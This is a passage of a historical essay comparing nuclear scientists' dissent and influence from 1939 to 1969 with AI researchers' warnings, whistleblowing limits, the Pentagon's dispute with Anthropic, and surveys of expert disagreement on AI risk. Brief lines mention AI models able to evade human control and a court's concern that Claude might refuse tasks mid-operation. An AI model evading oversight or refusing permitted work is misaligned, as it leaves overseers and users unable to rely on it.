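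On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one not to reinstate Oppenheimer's clearance (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The majority cited defects of character and his associations, and said it gave no weight to his opinions about the hydrogen bomb. The dissenter, Henry Smyth, was the physicist who had written the official wartime report on the atomic bomb. In *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, Smyth (1954) agreed with Gray's board that Oppenheimer was completely loyal, and did not believe he was a security risk.

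Oppenheimer's contract as a consultant was due to expire the next day. According to TIME, Eugene Zuckert, one of the commissioners, said that simply letting it lapse was impractical because the clearance had allowed Oppenheimer to advise other scientists too. The AEC could have stopped asking for his advice at any time, but others could have kept consulting him about secret work as long as he had the clearance.

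Oppenheimer's opponents had real grounds for a case against his clearance, but they would probably not have brought it if his advice had been more welcome. His conduct over Chevalier would have troubled any security officer, and their dinner in Paris was recent. But the AEC had known about most of his left-wing past, including Chevalier's approach, when it cleared him in 1947. The main change by 1953 was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb and made enemies in the Air Force and the AEC.

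In December 2022 the US Secretary of Energy, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance. She found that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had wanted to discredit him in debates about nuclear weapons. She did not reinvestigate the charges. Oppenheimer had died 55 years earlier, so the annulment could not restore his influence.

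### Did these cases silence scientists?

People who decide to keep quiet seldom leave a record of it, so the evidence is mostly indirect. The historian Wang has studied it most closely, and her book *American Science in an Age of Anxiety* covers several lesser-known scientists as well as Condon. *Atomic secrets and the red scare*, a review of the book in Physics World, summarises her argument that the Federation of American Scientists won civilian control by campaigning in public, but that scientists retreated as anticommunism grew and negotiated in private for limited goals. In her account, this seemed to help at first, but in the long run they gave up any significant influence on security policy.

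The Federation's statements support part of this. In March 1948 its chairman accused HUAC of a "deliberate smear" against Condon, and the Federation asked members to write to Congress. Five years later its committee on loyalty and security said the new programme might be a step "in the right direction" and thought it too early to say more. The committee offered scientists informal advice but refused to judge the merits of individual cases. The change in tone is striking, although a new policy gives less cause for anger than an attack on a colleague.

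Fear also set scientists against one another. According to AIP, Oppenheimer told a security officer during the war that two of his students, Bernard Peters and David Bohm, were "truly dangerous". HUAC later asked him to confirm his remarks about Peters, who had escaped to the United States after the Nazis held him at Dachau. He did, and it damaged Peters's reputation. According to the review in Physics World, most scientists who came under suspicion insisted that they were loyal instead of challenging the system, and in doing so accepted that the government was entitled to test their loyalty.

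But the movement was already in decline when HUAC published its charges against Condon in March 1948. Investigations may have kept scientists from reviving it, but they can't explain most of its decline.

Scientists also kept dissenting after 1954. According to *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)* (Aftergood, 2006), the Federation issued two public statements after the Oppenheimer case on how to reform the clearance system. Three years after Oppenheimer lost his clearance, thousands of scientists signed Linus Pauling's petition against nuclear testing. The scientists Eisenhower brought into the White House after Sputnik included Hans Bethe, so an adviser could evidently testify for Oppenheimer and oppose the hydrogen bomb, as Bethe had, without losing his career.

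These examples are weaker evidence that scientists felt free to dissent than they seem. Pauling was a chemist with a Nobel Prize who did not need a clearance for his work, and a young physicist on an AEC contract had more to lose. Signing a petition with thousands of others is also safer than leading a campaign. The president chose his own advisers, so their return shows that the government wanted scientific advice, but not that scientists felt free to oppose the government. The cases did not silence the profession, but they probably made scientists more careful about opposing the government in public, especially if they depended on secret work.

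### When the employer controls access

Most AI researchers who warn of catastrophe get their access to the newest systems from an employer, not a government clearance, and they lose that access on the day they leave. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he could describe what he had seen there, but he could not test the models the company built afterwards. An AI researcher's inside knowledge may be out of date within months, whereas Nichols thought Oppenheimer had become less essential over nine years.

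A company can also restrict what former employees say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public that May, and said it had never taken anyone's shares under them. The threat could still have worked, since the company had no reason to take shares from someone who signed and kept quiet. Condon knew what HUAC had said about him and could reply, but OpenAI's agreement was private, so the public had no way of knowing that former employees might be keeping quiet to protect their shares.

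Ordinary confidentiality agreements still apply, and some are reasonable, because publishing a model's design may help a rival or a criminal. But as with atomic secrets, the people who decide what is too dangerous to publish may also want to hide what is embarrassing.

Whistleblower laws give some protection. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, forbids developers to punish certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can deal with it. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out many of the engineers who might notice a problem. It is also designed for reports to officials, so it gives much less help to a researcher who tells the public that the whole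 industry is moving too fast. European Union rules protect people who report breaches of the EU's AI law, but they don't help a researcher whose warning involves no breach.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company and check its systems, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could have an insider's knowledge without an employee's salary or shares, which would make their warnings easier to believe. But they would enter only with the company's permission. If the company can also choose them, limit what they see, approve what they publish and end the arrangement, they will have to choose between speaking out and keeping their access, as the president's science advisers did. A law that gave evaluators the right to enter and to publish their findings would remove much of this pressure, though it would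 have to keep some dangerous details secret.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can still punish an AI company for dissent, and one federal judge found that the United States did so in 2026. Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to every use except mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to name the company a "supply chain risk" unless it dropped those exceptions.

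On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. Yet he said Anthropic would keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a dangerous supplier.

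The Pentagon issued its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the first was "illegal and baseless". Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) sets out her evidence. Trump and Hegseth had both publicly tied the designation to what Anthropic said. In an internal memorandum, the Pentagon also gave the company's dealings with the press as the reason for raising its risk level. The judge found that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked, and that Anthropic could have corrected the mistake if asked.

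The appeal court in Washington, D.C., upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law applied to what the company did, whatever its reasons. The judges reasoned that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the model would refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own work and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the company from the rest of the government. Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

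The appeal court's reasoning resembles the change Eisenhower made in 1953. The court accepted that Anthropic meant well but still let the Pentagon treat it as a risk, just as Gray's board found Oppenheimer loyal but advised against clearing him. Such a test can be sensible, since a supplier can cause serious harm without meaning to. But it also makes retaliation harder to prove, because the government has to show only a plausible risk, not bad intentions.

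The comparison has limits. Anthropic was arguing about how a customer could use its product, not warning that AI could kill everyone. The designation threatened the company's sales, but the government had no way to stop its researchers from studying their own models. The designation also didn't silence Anthropic's chief executive, who published his call to slow frontier AI in September, while the second case was still undecided. If the most advanced research moved into secret government programmes, officials could cut off a researcher's access by withdrawing their clearance, as they did with Oppenheimer.

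Anthropic could also take the government to court twice within weeks, and it had a business worth defending. An individual researcher would find it much harder to sue. Condon had the support of nine Nobel laureates and a president, but by the end of 1954 he was no longer willing to go through another review.

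## Unity and public disagreement among experts

An official can ignore an expert without taking away his clearance if another expert will give the opposite advice. In 1945 the scientists' split over the May–Johnson bill let congressmen choose which famous physicist to believe. Experts may disagree about facts, such as how powerful a weapon would be, or about values, such as whether any military advantage could justify killing a million civilians. Even if they agree on both, they may disagree about remedies, such as whether a treaty would be safer than more weapons.

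Experts ought to lose the most credibility when they disagree about facts, because people consult them for facts. A physicist has no special authority on values and only a little on foreign policy. But listeners often can't tell whether experts are disagreeing about facts, values or policy. A senator who hears two physicists give opposite advice may decide that the physics is uncertain, even if the two agree on all the physics.

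### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Teller and Lawrence pressed for an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The AEC asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to pursue it. Eight of the nine advisers met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. The ninth, Seaborg, was in Europe.

All eight advised against developing the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though nobody could be sure without building and testing one. Once designers could ignite the fuel, they could cheaply add more, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb would limit its power. In the same report, the members urged the Atomic Energy Commission to study ways of producing more bomb material and to work harder on atomic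 weapons for the battlefield, so they were not opposed to nuclear weapons in general.

The members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee disagreed over how firmly to renounce the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. They argued that if the Soviets used one, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its atomic bombs. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted Truman to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

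Fermi's commitment to renouncing the H-bomb was weaker than Oppenheimer's. Fermi and Rabi would have made American restraint depend on the Soviet reply, while Oppenheimer signed the statement that renounced the weapon unconditionally. Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* describes Fermi's stand as much stronger than Oppenheimer's, but only his language was stronger.

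The Atomic Energy Commission's five commissioners also disagreed about whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. Their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), lists eleven technical points that all five accepted. These included that the bomb would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, that it had no apparent peaceful use, and that the Soviets could probably build one about as quickly as the Americans. Lilienthal, Smyth and Sumner Pike recommended against developing it, while Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach the Soviets secretly and go ahead if that failed.

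Dean argued that publicly renouncing the Super would hand the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, shake Western Europe's confidence and have no good effect on the Kremlin. Lilienthal thought that the atomic stockpile already deterred the Soviets, and that building the Super would convince much of the world that America had given up on peace. Smyth added that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than one to build.

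Teller had given his main reason four years earlier, in a letter to Fermi. He wrote that if a hydrogen bomb was possible, scientists could at most delay it by a few years. He also thought international control would be more stable if people knew how terrible the weapons could become. That was a prediction about governments, as was the majority's hope that American restraint would set an example.

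Most of the dispute concerned values and Soviet intentions, but the experts also disagreed about how soon the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. The advisory committee's majority thought it "by no means certain" that they would have one within a decade, whereas the commissioners expected them to keep pace with the United States. The commissioners were closer, since the Soviet Union tested a powerful hydrogen bomb in 1955.

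Supporters of the bomb lost the argument in the advisory committee and took it to Congress, much as the younger scientists had done in 1945. The commissioners told Truman that a congressional subcommittee had visited Los Alamos and the Berkeley laboratories and come back enthusiastic, and that several scientists had become "missionaries for the project". Senator McMahon, who had sponsored the scientists' bill in 1946, was preparing to have his committee act on the question.

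On 31 January 1950 Truman announced that he had told the AEC to continue work on the hydrogen bomb. He had overruled every adviser at the October meeting and three of the five commissioners, so his formal advisers were about as united as experts usually are. If Teller and Lawrence had joined them, Congress would have had less encouragement. The commissioners also doubted that an all-out programme could succeed without scientists' support. A wider refusal could therefore have delayed the bomb, but Truman would probably still have ordered it, because Dean's fear of a Soviet monopoly did not depend on disputed physics.

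The majority's position was also less firm than it sounded. When Teller's work showed in 1951 that a hydrogen bomb could be built, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition, largely because he thought the Soviets would inevitably build one too. The physicist Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's advice had been basically correct.

The committee's near-unanimity later hurt its chairman, Oppenheimer. At the 1954 hearing that ended with the loss of his clearance, he testified to a "surprising unanimity" among the advisers. According to the transcript in TIME, the AEC's lawyer challenged him. Seaborg had written to Oppenheimer before the committee met that he could not conclude the country should hold back from developing the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer also had to concede that the majority had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash programme. Experts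 who claim more agreement than they have make it easier for opponents to attack them.

### Could the Soviets hide their tests?

The next dispute seemed to be about facts. In the autumn of 1958, American underground tests showed that small explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had thought that summer. In 1959 Albert Latter, a RAND Corporation physicist and ally of Teller, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity would shake the ground far less than the same bomb in solid rock, making detection harder still.

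Bethe, who wanted a test ban, checked the theory and accepted it. He had to present it to the Soviet scientists at Geneva, who did not welcome the suggestion that their country might cheat. But he doubted that any government would secretly dig an enormous hole to test a few small weapons, and he thought the United States would lose little if one did. Teller thought any test that monitors could miss was a reason to reject the ban, because the Soviets might improve their weapons while the Americans stood still. By then the two men disagreed mainly about how much risk of cheating to accept.

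A central theme of the political scientist Robert Gilpin's *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962) was that political assumptions entered advice that scientists and officials both took to be technical. Gilpin grouped the scientists by those assumptions. One group thought the arms race was the greatest danger and wanted agreements to control it. The others put more weight on containing Soviet power. Some of them would accept limits on weapons once America had enough, and the rest, including Teller, wanted to keep developing new ones. Gilpin thought the American government had been wrong to treat the Geneva meeting as purely technical.

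A scientist's politics could affect his advice even if he was honest. Someone who feared Soviet cheating had good reason to spend months looking for ways to hide a test, while someone who feared the arms race had equally good reason to work on better detectors. Both could get the physics right and still give officials different impressions of whether a test ban was safe.

The AEC and the Defense Department disliked the ban, and the cavity theory gave them a respectable technical reason for demanding more inspections. By early 1963 the American and Soviet positions differed by only a few inspections a year. If American scientists had agreed that a small risk of hidden tests was tolerable, Kennedy could have accepted the Soviet number more easily. He would still have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and the Soviets might have withdrawn their offer, as they had with other concessions.

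### The missile defence hearings of 1969

In the spring of 1969, scientists testified before Senate committees for and against Nixon's missile defence system, by then called Safeguard. Nixon said that it would protect American missiles in their silos from a Soviet first strike. Bethe, York and the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky were among the critics, while Teller, Wigner and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter supported it.

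The sharpest exchange was over how many American missiles would survive a Soviet attack without Safeguard. Wohlstetter's estimate was far lower than that of George Rathjens, a critic from MIT. The estimates depended on how much blast a silo could withstand and whether the Soviets could quickly replace missiles that failed in flight. These were factual questions, but nobody could settle all of them in 1969, because some concerned Soviet weapons of the mid-1970s.

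Wohlstetter complained to the Operations Research Society of America about his opponents' analysis. In 1971 the society's committee largely took his side on the calculations. His opponents replied that the committee had ignored their main point, that Safeguard would not protect the silos well even if they needed protection. They had a good case, since an error about the size of the threat did not show that Safeguard would work.

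Officials wanted scientists on their side and sometimes exaggerated the support they had. When senators asked David Packard, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, which outside scientists he had consulted, he named Panofsky. Panofsky then testified that they had met by chance at an airport and that he opposed the system.

The Senate split evenly on Safeguard that August, so one more vote for the critics would have stopped the first two sites. If Teller, Wigner and Wohlstetter had joined the critics, Safeguard would probably have lost. But the vote was close partly because scientists had publicly broken with the government. For years Congress had heard about missile defence mainly from officials and the scientists who worked for them. Open disagreement helped the critics more than silence would have, because it weakened the Defense Department's claim to speak for science.

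### Experiments on expert dissent

These cases can't show how much public disagreement weakens experts' influence, because no one can observe the same events with the experts united. Psychologists and political scientists have tried to measure the effect with survey experiments, mostly about climate change.

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Reading about even a small sceptical minority made people doubt that the problem existed and reduced their support for dealing with it. According to *The gateway (mis)belief model*, support was significantly lower when people read of 80 per cent agreement than when they read of 98 per cent. Support was highest among people who heard nothing about a scientific debate,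 which suggests they had assumed near-total agreement. The effect did not depend on people's social or economic background.

Other experiments have tested whether telling people about a strong consensus increases belief. *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change* (Deryugina and Shurchkov, 2016) found that people told the extent of scientific agreement were more likely to say that humans were causing climate change. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested the same kind of message on 10,527 people. The message corrected their estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect, but increased their own belief in climate change only slightly.

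Researchers also dispute whether the change in belief leads to support for action. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) concluded from an experiment with 1,104 Americans that a higher estimate of the consensus causes people to believe in climate change, which in turn affects their support for action. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion*, a reanalysis of the same data, objects that the later steps are only correlations. An experiment on vaccines, *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, supports that objection. People who thought medical scientists agreed were more likely to support vaccination, but telling people that 97 per cent of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe had no clear effect on their support.

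Expert agreement can lose its power to persuade when the science becomes politicised. *Partisanship, Politicization, and Climate Change* describes an experiment on 1,329 Americans in July 2014, in which a consensus statement lost its effect on nearly all partisans once they heard that the science had become politicised. This suggests that the atomic scientists, even when they agreed with one another, risked making their agreement less persuasive by lobbying.

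All these experiments concern agreement about facts, and none tests what happens when experts agree that a danger is real but disagree about the remedy, as Dean and Lilienthal did. In that case the effect could be much smaller, or people might notice only the disagreement. The experiments also dealt with topics on which scientific agreement was very high, and AI researchers could not honestly claim such agreement.

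### How far AI researchers agree

AI Impacts, a research group, has run the largest regular survey of AI researchers since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the 2023 round. The group ran the next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 (Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). For that round, it invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023. About a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people invited by mistake. Researchers at frontier AI companies were probably under-represented, because their employers now publish less.

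The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent a year earlier. A quarter gave at least 25 per cent. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence, described the result to TVW, a Washington State broadcaster, as a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". This overstates the result, because some respondents may have been thinking of a future in which people survive but no longer control their affairs.

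A median also does not show how far apart researchers are. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that researchers' answers to this question in one large survey ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. Physicists in 1949 could estimate the power of a hydrogen bomb within a much narrower range.

Cybernews, a technology publication, polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. Both surveys asked about the pace of development, but AI Impacts asked which pace would make people most optimistic about the next five years, while Cybernews asked what should happen to frontier AI.

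| Preferred pace | AI Impacts, December 2024 | Cybernews, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | 34% | Under 20%, including all other answers |
| Current pace | 29% | 25.5% |
| Slower | 34% | 39.2% |
| Temporary pause | Not an option | 15.7% |

Researchers may have turned against rapid development after the incidents of 2026, but the surveys' questions and samples differ too much to show it. With only 103 respondents, even a perfectly random poll would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the 55 per cent support for a slowdown or a pause might not reflect a majority of researchers.

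Experts can also appear to agree because a question sets a low threshold. The specialists in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. But a financial loss of $100 billion counted as catastrophic, and an expert could expect such a loss without fearing for human survival.

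### What they disagree about

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI, but they give the public very different advice. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to estimate it. Bengio told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were on the horizon and that deploying them would be unacceptable. LeCun considers fears of an AI takeover overblown, and TVW quotes him as calling "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger.

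*Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of debates about AI risk, traces the dispute over extinction to different predictions about how the technology will develop and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun, according to the paper, expects engineers to develop AI gradually and fix its faults as they appear. Nobody in the debate thinks extinction would be acceptable, whereas people who argue about AI companions also disagree about what makes a relationship good.

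The main disagreement among AI researchers is about facts, and that kind of disagreement should damage their credibility most. It is also hard to resolve, because an accident that people recover from can support LeCun's view as easily as Hinton's. Part of the division may come from where people work. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on 25 interviews, found that researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed AI improving itself, while academics were systematically sceptical. The company researchers see newer systems, but they also work with people who share their expectations.

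Which dangers deserve attention is partly a question of values. After the open letters of 2023, AI ethics researchers objected that the signers neglected humanitarian and environmental harms that AI was already causing, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). A person can accept Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent and still think a government should deal with surveillance or fraud first. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

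People who want to slow AI development disagree about how. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about half. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters Amodei's call for companies to coordinate was not enough, because companies exaggerated the need for coordination and could stop on their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of Scher's institute, wrote in 2023 that air strikes should be an option for destroying data centres in countries that broke limits on computing power. Many of the 25 interviewees doubted that fixed "red lines" would work and preferred rules that make companies disclose what they are doing.

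LeCun's objection goes further, because a limit on computing power would need an authority to enforce it, and he fears central control more than he fears AI. Even if he came to share Hinton's estimate of the risk, he might still oppose the remedies many of Hinton's supporters want. "Slowdown" can mean anything from a two-week halt at one company to a worldwide ban backed by force, so when a majority in a poll favors one, legislators learn very little about which law researchers would support.

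*Making AI Inevitable* (2025) notes that policy leaders have often deferred to AI experts even though the experts are divided. A president can accurately cite LeCun to oppose new rules or Bengio to support a pause.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) concedes that AI experts disagree immensely, but points out that climate scientists once did too, and reached a consensus only after long effort. It suggests starting with things that people on both sides want, such as better ways to measure what AI systems can do. In the AI Impacts survey, 72 per cent of respondents already wanted more research on AI safety. But researchers can easily agree on that because it would bring them more work and would not require any company to stop training a model.

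## Timing

One explanation of the atomic scientists' record is that even when experts agree, governments heed them only after a shocking demonstration of a danger and before rival interests have become entrenched. Officials listened to the scientists for some months after Hiroshima because they knew the bomb was real but had not decided what to do with it. On this view, the Franck Report came too early and later calls to give up nuclear weapons came too late. The explanation would be wrong if governments had acted on a warning before any demonstration, or long after their armies had come to depend on the weapon.

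### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

Ten years before Hiroshima, Szilard was already worried that scientists would act too late. In 1934 he patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, and he persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. The next year he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected to fail, and Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, quotes his prediction that action would seem premature to many people "until it will be too late to take any action". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time.

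In January 1939 Szilard learned that other physicists had discovered how to split uranium, and he asked for secrecy again. Fermi, then at Columbia University in New York, answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but that Fermi thought caution meant playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while he thought it meant assuming that one would happen.

In March, German troops occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. Days later Fermi gave way to his colleagues and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to delay the Columbia results. British physicists promised their support. Only Frédéric Joliot's team in France had yet to agree. It had just reported that splitting uranium releases neutrons, the particles that could go on to split more atoms. In early April the French replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They cited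 an American press report, which actually concerned a harmless side effect. They also feared that rivals would publish first and that they would lose money for research on nuclear power. Later that month they published an estimate of how many neutrons each splitting atom releases, which prompted official research in Britain and Germany.

A year later American physicists accepted the limits on publication that the French had refused. In June 1940, as the German army was defeating France, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send papers on uranium to a committee before printing them. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks Breit's committee controlled all American publication on the subject.

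The physicists therefore restrained themselves five years before anyone exploded a bomb. The shock of the war was enough to make them act, without any demonstration of what uranium could do. Their task was also easier than persuading a government, since authors and editors could carry out the whole plan themselves.

Their secrecy may have set back Germany's nuclear project. Fermi withheld his measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for reactors. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Katja Grace, who studied Szilard for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded more cautiously that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that it was far behind for unrelated reasons, according to MIRI's *New report* (2015).

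### Bohr's appeals

Bohr's proposal depended on acting before the bomb was ready. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned in London how far the Allies had got, and decided that they should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. In *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'*, Aaserud describes how Bohr reached Roosevelt and Churchill through friends. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, put Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt, reported that the president was impressed, and encouraged Bohr to tell Churchill so.

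Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Allied landings in Normandy. The president of the Royal Society had feared that Bohr's "inarticulate whisper" would be lost on a preoccupied prime minister. Churchill argued with his own scientific adviser for much of the meeting, and Bohr hardly had a chance to explain himself.

Roosevelt gave Bohr a friendly hearing on 26 August and promised to raise the idea with Churchill, but the two leaders rejected it when they met in September. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces their note on the project, which the British code-named Tube Alloys. In it, they refused to inform the world about the project "with a view to an international agreement" and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities. In lectures that The New York Review of Books published, Oppenheimer said he thought they had misunderstood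 Bohr, and explained that Bohr had wanted a private approach to Stalin rather than a public announcement.

Neither leader had seen an atomic explosion, so Bohr's failure fits the claim that governments wait for a demonstration, but there are other explanations. Churchill was suspicious of Bohr because the Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had invited him to Moscow, although Bohr had written his refusal with the help of British intelligence. The two leaders had also begun to settle on their own plans almost a year before Hiroshima, when they agreed in the same note to keep developing atomic energy together, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat.

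In March 1945 Bohr also wrote that if the Allies delayed their offer, especially until competing programmes were well advanced, it might look like coercion, which no great nation would accept. The bombing of Hiroshima made American officials more willing to listen to scientists, but it also made an American offer look more like a threat. Scientists therefore had their best chance of persuading Washington when Moscow was less likely to accept, though Stalin might also have refused in 1944.

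Advice that comes too early may still be useful later. Von Hippel writes that Bohr and Pugwash influenced Gorbachev's policies of openness and common security in the 1980s. Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, credited the Russell-Einstein manifesto with inspiring their "new thinking". Politicians like to claim famous forerunners, so this is weak evidence that the scientists caused the change, but their ideas were at least available when a Soviet leader wanted them.

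### The opening of 1945 and 1946

In November 1945 Truman declared that no country could keep a monopoly of atomic weapons. By the following March, a government panel wanted an international body to run the world's uranium mines. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why officials took such radical proposals seriously. People expected atomic weapons to destroy cities in any future major war. They had just lived through a terrible war and felt that ordinary politics had failed. Governments were already founding new international bodies, including the United Nations. The scientists also had the prestige and the organisations to press their case.

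Most of these reasons had as much to do with the war as with the bomb. Yet Zaidi and Dafoe say that no other weapon was the subject of such proposals in the 1940s, even though the war had made people distrust ordinary politics in general, so the bomb itself must have contributed. It might have had less effect without a recent war.

Hatz writes that radical proposals received serious consideration between 1944 and 1951, the period that Zaidi and Dafoe study. The dates of the decisions suggest that this period was much shorter. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected Bohr's idea in September 1944, and Truman's administration had given up hope of agreement by the middle of 1946. The American government seriously pursued international control for less than a year.

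### Why the opening closed

Two explanations for the closing are hostility between the United States and the Soviet Union and the bomb's growing role in military planning.

The dates support the explanation that blames US–Soviet hostility. In February and March 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring, the American diplomat George Kennan sent a long telegram warning about Soviet intentions, Churchill gave his speech about an "iron curtain" across Europe, and the Soviet Union missed a deadline for withdrawing its troops from Iran. All this happened before the State Department published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report on 28 March.

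The arsenal grew later, from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Military planners were already counting on bombs they did not have. Officials also valued the bomb as a defence for Europe while American armies shrank, but this reason too depended on hostility with the Soviet Union.

If hostility alone had closed the opening, better relations should have reopened it. When relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the superpowers restricted nuclear tests, but neither gave up its weapons. The two countries were still rivals, so this is an imperfect test of the two explanations. But hostility probably explains why the opening closed in 1946, and military dependence on the bomb helps explain why later agreements were so limited.

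### Cases that do not fit

The test ban of 1963 is hard to reconcile with the claim that scientists must act before interests become entrenched, because both superpowers had by then been building nuclear weapons for well over a decade. Demonstrations of the danger did matter, but they could change minds only if people heard about them. The American test of 1954 contaminated both the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and a Japanese fishing boat. Von Hippel writes that the United States successfully hushed up what happened on the atoll. But the boat returned to Japan with a sick crew, one of whom died, and this caused a worldwide furore.

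Even then, nine years passed before the treaty. Khrushchev rejected Sakharov's advice in 1961 and signed two years later, after the missile crisis. By that time scientists had measured the fallout and studied how to detect tests, so they had a proposal ready when the politics changed, as Kingdon recommends.

Biologists accepted limits on their research although no disaster had occurred. In 1972 Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and colleagues persuaded him to stop. Two years later a committee he chaired asked for a moratorium on some experiments of this kind. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reports that biologists kept to the moratorium despite their disagreements. A conference in 1975 replaced it with guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health made a condition of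 funding.

A demonstration can also help the scientists' opponents. After the Soviet atomic test of 1949, Truman went ahead with the hydrogen bomb, although the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers had recommended against it.

| Case | Had people seen the danger? | Had rival interests settled? | Who acted on the advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's secrecy plan, 1939 | No | Partly, since the French wanted priority and funding | American and British physicists, but not the French |
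| Breit's committee, 1940 | No, but war had begun in Europe | Not firmly | American physicists and editors |
| Bohr's appeals, 1944 | No | Partly, since Britain and America had joint plans | Nobody |
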